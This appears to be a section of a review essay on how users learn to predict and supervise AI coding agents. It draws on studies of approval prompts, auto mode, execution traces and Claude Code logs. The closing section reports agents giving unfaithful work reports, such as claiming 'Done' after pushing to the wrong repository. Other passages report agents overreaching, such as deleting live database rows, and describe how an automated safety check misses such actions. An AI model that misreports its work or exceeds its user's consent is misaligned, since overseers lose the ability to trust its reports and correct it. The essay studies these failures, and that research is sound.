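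But the models' abilities often didn't follow the same pattern. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a similar gap, in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably recognise examples of it.

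This mismatch can make a stronger model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might judge the first model correctly but wrongly conclude that the second can do all three. If she has 100 questions of each kind, she gives the weaker model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the stronger model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she would be better off with the weaker model.

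The cost of errors also determines how confident she should be before using a model at all. If a wrong answer costs *α* times what a right one is worth, and she thinks the chance of a right answer is *b*, using the model pays when *b* > *α*(1 − *b*), or

*b* > *α*/(1 + *α*).

Someone deciding whether to use a model to answer a question needs 50% confidence that it will be right if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% confidence if it does 99 times as much harm. Vafa and his co-authors scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs about each model matched the questions it got right. GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, with 0.392.

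That difference is small, and it comes from BERT's predictions of what people would believe. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and the researchers divide by the total weight, so a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering a question it got wrong, and Alpaca about the same. If people caught 38% of one model's 100 errors and 39% of another's 500, they would miss 62 errors from the first and 305 from the second. The result is therefore better evidence that people can't foresee a stronger model's failures than that they would be safer with a weaker model.

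### Judging a machine by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux offer an explanation for some of these mistakes. They argue that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI too. They call this assumption human projection.

People who expect an AI to fail most often on the problems they find hard will draw strong conclusions from its mistakes on easy ones. Suppose good students solve 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, and weak students solve 90% and 30%. A weak student is ten times as likely as a good one to fail an easy problem, but only three and a half times as likely to fail a hard one. A teacher should therefore lower their opinion of a student more after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. The same inference is unsound for an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to how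 hard people find the problem.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and was about as likely to fail the easy ones as the hard ones. Yet the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. They expected this less strongly than people predicting another human's results. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

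Feedback did not fully correct this in another experiment, where people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or the AI and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. A programmer might likewise predict her agent better if she thought of it less as a colleague.

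People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat, which is a misunderstanding a person might have, or it might recommend a baby food. 49% of parents who saw the more reasonable kind of error later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. This is a bad way to judge a coding agent, because a bizarre command is easy to spot, while a plausible mistake in the refund code could stay in the shop's software for months.

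More recent evidence on easy and hard mistakes is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams.

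Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment saw the AI's result on only one other problem, while Anthis and colleagues showed theirs ten attempts and then a summary of the results. People who know the error rate may pay less attention to which tasks the AI got wrong. If so, knowing the rate would help the programmer estimate how often her agent fails but not where. The main comparison in the 2026 study doesn't show whether people learned where the tool failed, because it averages their bids over simple and complex diagrams.

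Even the error rate affected bids less than it should have. People who saw the tool fail once in ten tries bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw it fail five times bid 21 cents. The success rate the second group saw was 44% lower, but their bids were only 22% lower. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and may have doubted they could do it well. That would explain low bids in general, but not why the two groups' bids differed so little.

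### Learning a model's weak spots

More experience doesn't necessarily give people a detailed picture of an AI's abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of AI agents worked out what the agents could do only by trial and error, and their ideas remained incomplete and tied to particular tasks. Each user had only two tasks, so the programmer's sixty runs should teach her more.

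The programmer also sees the steps the agent takes, which Lee and See would expect to help her predict what it will do elsewhere. But people can misread the steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read AI models' written reasoning and answered multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which. They got 29% right, barely better than guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Commands are easier to interpret in one respect, because they record what the agent did, but the programmer still has to work out why.

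Another approach is to tell people where a model fails, as Beggiato did with the drivers who read a correct description of their cruise control. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5, an older model, for each of 20 exam questions. The researchers then taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the participants became better at predicting when it would fail. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

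The lesson raised accuracy from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but lowered it from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions where they didn't fit. Similarly, if the programmer learns that her agent is "bad with databases", she may distrust queries that it writes well.

An earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found no benefit from the same kind of teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know that a model will probably be wrong and still be unable to answer the question themselves. The programmer may rightly suspect that a database query is wrong and not know how to fix it, though she could ask a colleague.

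Such lessons may cover a smaller share of the failures as models improve. The same researchers sorted school maths problems into kinds and looked for those that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such kinds for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Most of GPT-4o's errors were therefore on kinds of problem it usually got right, although sorting the problems differently might have revealed more patterns. If the programmer's agent is like this, a list of its known weaknesses will miss most of its failures, and she will also need to review some of the work she expects to be fine.

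During the three weeks of watching, she can test how well she predicts failures by writing down, before each run starts, whether she expects it to fail. Suppose she predicts failure for twelve of the sixty tasks, and three of the sixty fail. Picking twelve tasks at random would catch all three failures less than 1% of the time, so catching all three would be good evidence that she has learned something. But random picks would catch at least two about 10% of the time, so catching two could easily be luck.

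## How Claude Code users changed their supervision with experience

People who work with coding agents also have to predict what an AI will do when they decide how closely to supervise each job, and the agent's maker can record those decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) traces how users' supervision of Claude Code changed with experience.

### What Anthropic logged

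Anthropic studied interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent exchange messages, from users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. It compared the sessions by how many the user had already had. It measured how often sessions ran on full automatic approval, with no action waiting for the user's consent, and how often users interrupted a turn. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

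Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so no second model was reviewing the actions in those sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic explains both trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people who stop approving each action still monitor the agent, perhaps with a better sense of when to intervene, and the programmer's habit of checking could continue in that form.

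However, most of these turns were too short for anyone to start other work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Someone who watches the agent for 45 seconds may not keep watching through a two-hour job.

### Who was left after 750 sessions

Automatic approval could become more common with experience even if nobody changed their habits, because users who don't use it might quit at a higher rate. Similarly, the Volvo drivers' average distraction may have risen partly because cautious drivers gave up the system. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically. If 100 of them and 150 of the other 800 reach session 750, the share on automatic approval will have doubled from 20% to 40%.

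Less skilled users seem to give up more easily. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, apparent novices at a task abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may come back to Claude Code later, and those who leave for good aren't necessarily the ones who approve actions by hand.

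Few people could have reached 750 sessions. The study appeared on February 18, 2026, at most 152 days after these users signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that much may have had little patience for approval prompts from the start.

Users also ran their later sessions on newer models. If the agent had improved, it was reasonable to delegate more to it. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. If it judged them correctly, staff intervened less as the agent became more reliable, which is consistent with calibrated trust.

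The starting point of 20% is also hard to interpret. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may have approved by hand only because they hadn't found the setting to change this. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

### Why people interrupted more

Anthropic explains the extra interruptions by noting that people who no longer approve each action have to stop the agent in some other way. The switch to automatic approval can't easily explain the whole rise. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions. If sessions had similar numbers of turns and only the approval setting affected how often people interrupted, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. The real gap is unlikely to be that large,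 so experienced users probably also interrupted more than new users did under the same approval setting.

Experienced users may have interrupted more often because they were doing harder work, as Anthropic suggests, since people interrupted more on complex tasks. Longer turns would also raise the rate. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five. A user who stops the agent after one action in a hundred will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns, 9% of nine-action turns and 11% of twelve-action turns, without paying any more attention to each action. The figures from the two studies can't simply be combined, because being an expert at a task differs from having had many sessions. But if turns grew from five actions to nine as people gained experience, that alone would account for the rise in interruptions.

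Many interruptions also had little to do with catching faults. Anthropic used a Claude model to group the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% came from users who had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% came from users who had changed their requirements. These figures combine all users, so we can't tell from them which kind of interruption grew with experience.

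Interruptions rose with experience by four in every hundred turns. People can't interrupt an agent they never look at, so at least some experienced users were still watching. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

### The faults nobody interrupted

Interruption rates leave out the faults that users don't notice. Two programmers might each stop the agent because of a fault in 3 turns out of 100. If the agent went wrong in 4 of the 100 turns for the first and 12 for the second, the first missed one fault and the second missed nine, yet they would look equally vigilant in Anthropic's logs. When a user moves on to harder jobs, her interruptions and missed faults can both rise.

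Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to make public. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. But they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. Most correction therefore came after the agent had produced a result. By Anthropic's measure, a user who switched from interrupting the agent to sending back its finished work would appear to be supervising less.

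However, frequent correction did not make the code secure. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it together, but the agent's code introduced about three times as many detected security weaknesses per line.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reported a 93% approval rate for individual actions.

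The 97% approval rate may mean that many users click through by reflex, as Anthropic concludes, but careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A researcher can tell the two apart only by knowing how each responded to the dangerous prompt.

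The high rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, either. A plan contains more choices that a user might want to change than a command that runs the tests, and rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started.

The contrast does fit the reasons developers give for stepping in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan lets people judge the agent's direction and the size of the change, while a prompt for a single command shows little of either.

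Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as letting the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Even a user in Manual mode might therefore never see a prompt for the most dangerous actions.

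### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a coding study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

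Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining counts follow:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, a tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

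Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The difference looks like the monitoring decay that psychologists found in flight simulators, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

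The testers were not working on their own projects, which matters more for the human result than for the automated one. People whose own files or customers are at risk have more reason to read a prompt, but people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger, but a poor estimate of how often the programmer would miss one in the shop's software.

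Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%. However, users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

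People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer.

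It probably helped Yan's participants that overreach made up more than a third of the actions they judged, which often reminded them to look for it, and that they answered only 18 prompts. The programmer's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers. If her agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, she will approve hundreds of harmless commands before she sees a harmful one.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. A third group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went through, they personally approved 133.

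### How developers decide when to look away

Developers give several reasons for approving things they haven't read closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. A third of those asked about permission requests said they had become less careful with them over time. Almost as many said they paid less attention to an agent after it had worked reliably several times. Some interviewees supervised the agent less closely when it ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do, and others did so when they were in a hurry.

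Some of these reasons are better than others by Moray's standard, which weighs the effort of checking against the risk. A series of reliable runs is evidence that faults are less likely. A sandbox makes some faults less harmful, but a silent defect in the refund code will do the same damage once the programmer moves the code into the shop's software. A deadline makes the time for a review more valuable, but doesn't make a fault less likely or harmful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

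Familiarity with the prompts is the weakest reason to supervise less. Another interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Similar requests may well be safe, but someone who stops reading them can't tell when one is different. Anthropic's testers faced this problem when a dangerous command appeared in place of a routine one.

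People also have reasons to look more closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. These are sensible rules for risky actions, but they wouldn't alert the programmer to a forgotten refund case, because the agent doesn't ask permission to leave something out.

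How much freedom developers give their agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while average differences between activities explained about 2%. The rest includes differences in how each developer treats particular activities, so individuals may still adjust to the task. But developers did not agree on which tasks an agent could safely do alone, though they might have if using agents had taught them all the same thing about where agents fail.

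Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions closely. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not reliably use more safeguards to compensate.

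Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and people who are deeply involved with agents may simply hear about more of them. Still, the result casts doubt on whether hearing about other people's accidents would affect programmers the way the Berlin students were affected when their own aid failed.

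Some developers had largely stopped watching agents work by the summer of 2025. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that the developers rarely followed an agent's steps as it worked. They relied instead on agreeing a plan beforehand, then on passing tests and a quick look through the results. They also gave agents small tasks, so there was less to watch.

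These developers often used what they had learned about agents' failures when preparing a job. They listed things the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions, and broke up jobs in which it might make inconsistent decisions. One described deciding how much guidance to give based on a sense of what the agent got wrong and what it almost always got right. This is the mental model that watching is supposed to build, and it can still be useful when the agent runs in the background. Logs of interruptions would not show it, because a well-prepared run gives the user less reason to interrupt.

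The same developers could also trust an agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One used an agent to build a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted that he wasn't a good judge of Go. When the programmer gives her agent work outside her expertise, she too may find fewer faults only because she can't recognise them.

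### Starting with automatic approval

Anthropic used the experiment with the testers to help justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code that August. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The change therefore also affects people who use Claude for work other than programming.

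The automated check has two stages, according to Anthropic's engineering post. A fast, cautious filter first decides whether to block an action, and a slower stage then reasons about anything the filter flags. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

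The check does not cover edits to files inside the project, where a silent defect in the refund code would appear. In an early test, it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

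Anthropic conceded in that post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The software developer Simon Willison said of the August results that the check still let through 11% of the planted commands, but he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe.

In February, Anthropic recorded a gradual shift among users from approving actions to letting them through, but many people no longer start by approving actions. A new user on one of these plans may never go through a period of approving each step. Given how few testers refused the dangerous command, she probably loses little protection by skipping it. How much she loses as a learner depends on whether she would have read the prompts. Reading them might have taught her which commands the agent uses and where it tends to look for things, though she can still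 learn this in auto mode by choosing to watch. She would have learned little by clicking through them without reading.

Users who start in auto mode resemble Bainbridge's later operators, who had never run the plant by hand. Some of them will still have to approve actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, so the first approval prompt a person sees may come when the agent is already having trouble. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

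The change of default also makes it possible to test whether approving actions teaches people anything. People who joined one of the affected plans in July 2026 and kept the default settings had two to six weeks of manual approval before the default changed, roughly as long as the programmer's three weeks of watching, while people who joined in late August had none. Researchers could give both groups the same finished runs, some with planted faults, and ask them to predict which new tasks the agent would fail.

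## Supervising an agent live and checking its record afterwards

Anthropic's logs record how often people approved or interrupted an agent's steps, but not whether doing so helped them judge the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model, and worked in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

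### Approving every step

The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. He and colleagues varied who controlled each stage, which gave four groups of about 60 people. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent began, and others had to accept it as written. During execution, some saw each action beforehand and could let it proceed, give feedback or choose a different one, much as with an approval prompt. For the rest, the agent carried out the plan without their involvement.

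For each job, participants said whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they answered yes and the outcome was correct, or no and it was wrong. The table leaves out jobs in which a participant's edits made the plan worse.

| Planning | Execution | Correct results | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Agent alone | 54% | 66% |
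| Agent alone | User approved each action | 53% | 65% |
| User could edit the plan | Agent alone | 50% | 64% |
| User could edit the plan | User approved each action | 58% | 65% |

Someone who always answered yes would be calibrated whenever the result was correct, and so would score between 50% and 58%. Participants scored higher, so they had some ability to tell good results from bad. But people who had approved every action were no better at this than people who had approved none. Taking part also didn't significantly change how they rated the agent on a trust questionnaire at the end. It did make them less confident in the stage they had taken part in, but this didn't help them pick out the wrong results.

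The currency job suggests why. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the agent always left out one exchange. Even so, 52% of those who took no part in the execution trusted the result, as did 56% of those who approved every action. Each action the second group approved was fine, and no prompt appeared for the missing exchange.

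Approving actions helped people more when the mistake was an action they could see. In the travel job, the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When it followed its own plan without supervision, 6% of the trips were correct, compared with 23% when people approved each action. Even with approval, more than three-quarters of the people got a wrong result, though they could have corrected the itinerary.

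Participants also trusted plans too much. Three of the six plans had faults, yet between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit those plans said they trusted them. Even with a flawless plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who agree a plan and then look only at the results. With an agent this unreliable, such developers would have to check the results carefully.

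People who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted this agent more and were slightly worse at judging its results (experience had a correlation of −0.20 with calibrated trust). The correlation is weak, and their experience was with other systems, but the result does not support the idea that use alone teaches people when to trust an agent.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

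Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people whose main job was to watch. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors. One site had a pre-ticked box allowing data sharing, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks on these sites themselves and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent, on the other eight. They watched the agent on recorded video, which they could pause, let run to show approval, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing.

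Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. Supervisors did worse in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation with or without supervision. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

The agent was probably responsible for some of the improvement. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five, so the supervisor's judgment mattered most in those five. Supervision seems to have helped there, although people still avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they did the task themselves.

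The supervisors usually stepped in at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them avoid some manipulations that they never recognised. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. The difference is small, but it fits what they said in interviews. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one "did not even see other ones". Similarly, a programmer who stops a suspicious run may prevent a problem in that run but learn little about where her agent fails, unless she finds out what was wrong.

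The display made supervision harder. It showed the agent's plan as text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent did what it did. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

Nobody in this experiment worked from a record, so it can't show whether watching is better than reading one. It does show that people can miss things while watching live. A record at least doesn't change while someone is reading it.

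### Reading the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use records of an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and stores its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow the agent live or read its execution trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

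The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent had raised the matter and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In a different task, a participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a food order when the basket held only two.

Most participants didn't read the trace from beginning to end. They found it long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened. Many looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This catches absurd answers efficiently but can miss plausible ones that are wrong, such as an estimated ticket price that looks like a real one.

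The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, though, so harder flowchart tasks may explain some of the gap.

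Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This weakens the best argument for watching, Lee and See's idea that people can infer how well a system performs from how it works. A sensible process with one bad step can still give a wrong answer, and someone who judges the process as a whole may miss that step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the text or screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They judged 73% correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

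That small gain, two extra correct judgments, came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. The averages reported for each kind of judgment imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new display. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error instead of 271, though this difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident in their verdict when they missed an error, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

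The checklist probably contributed to the false confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

Another experiment raised trust without changing what the agent did. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people replays of runs with the same outcomes in two interfaces. One was a conversation with the agent. The other, TaskVM, listed what the user wanted to change, what had to stay the same, and what the applications currently showed. People reported more trust with TaskVM and felt more able to recover from mistakes. Some of that may be reasonable, because TaskVM checks the screen separately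 instead of relying on the agent's report that a job is done. But a company that measured only its users' trust couldn't tell whether the agent or the display had improved.

### Confidence in delegating without watching

Developers often run several agents at once, so they cannot follow each one closely. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this that works out which tasks can safely run side by side, keeps a summary of each agent's session, and has a dashboard that marks agents as running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes on each of two small applications, using the tool for one and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. The researchers asked them, among other things, whether they felt confident delegating without watching.

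The tool made participants faster, and they finished an average of 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. They also rated themselves better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them, with the average rising from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. Their confidence in delegating without watching rose only from 4.1 to 4.6, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.108). Their trust in the agents' output and their feeling of being in control barely changed. Long and colleagues studied only 16 people, so they could have missed a modest effect.

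If developers' confidence really did stay about the same, that was sensible, because the dashboard showed them that an agent had finished, not that its code was right. They were more cautious than the people who saw the checklist in the third trace study, who became more confident even though they caught no more errors. However, both of Long's conditions involved supervising agents, so the experiment can't show whether a period of watching makes people more ready to stop.

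In interviews, some developers said that with the tool they lost a benefit of their usual way of working. Having to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they returned to it had refreshed their memory. One described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". That representation resembles the up-to-date sense of the process that Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to acquire. The developers' accounts are only impressions, because nobody tested what they remembered.

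Users can also lose track of their own part in the work. Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed 14 developers. One of them, after working in a second window, could not remember what they had told Copilot to do in the first. Half of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results for this reason. It is hard to judge work without remembering what one asked for, and a record can restore that completely.

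### When the agent writes the record

Most people who return to a finished job first see the agent's own report of what it did, which is much shorter than the execution trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares such reports with the traces, using sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection in which Baumann and colleagues studied how developers correct their agents.

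Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the trace contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more. The work did not necessarily fail in those cases, because an agent that says a feature works without having tried it has made an unsupported claim even if the feature turns out to work.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

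| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent added four to-do items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without testing it separately |
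| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the previous version |

These shares describe mistakes that users noticed. Mistakes that are harder to notice may have a different mix.

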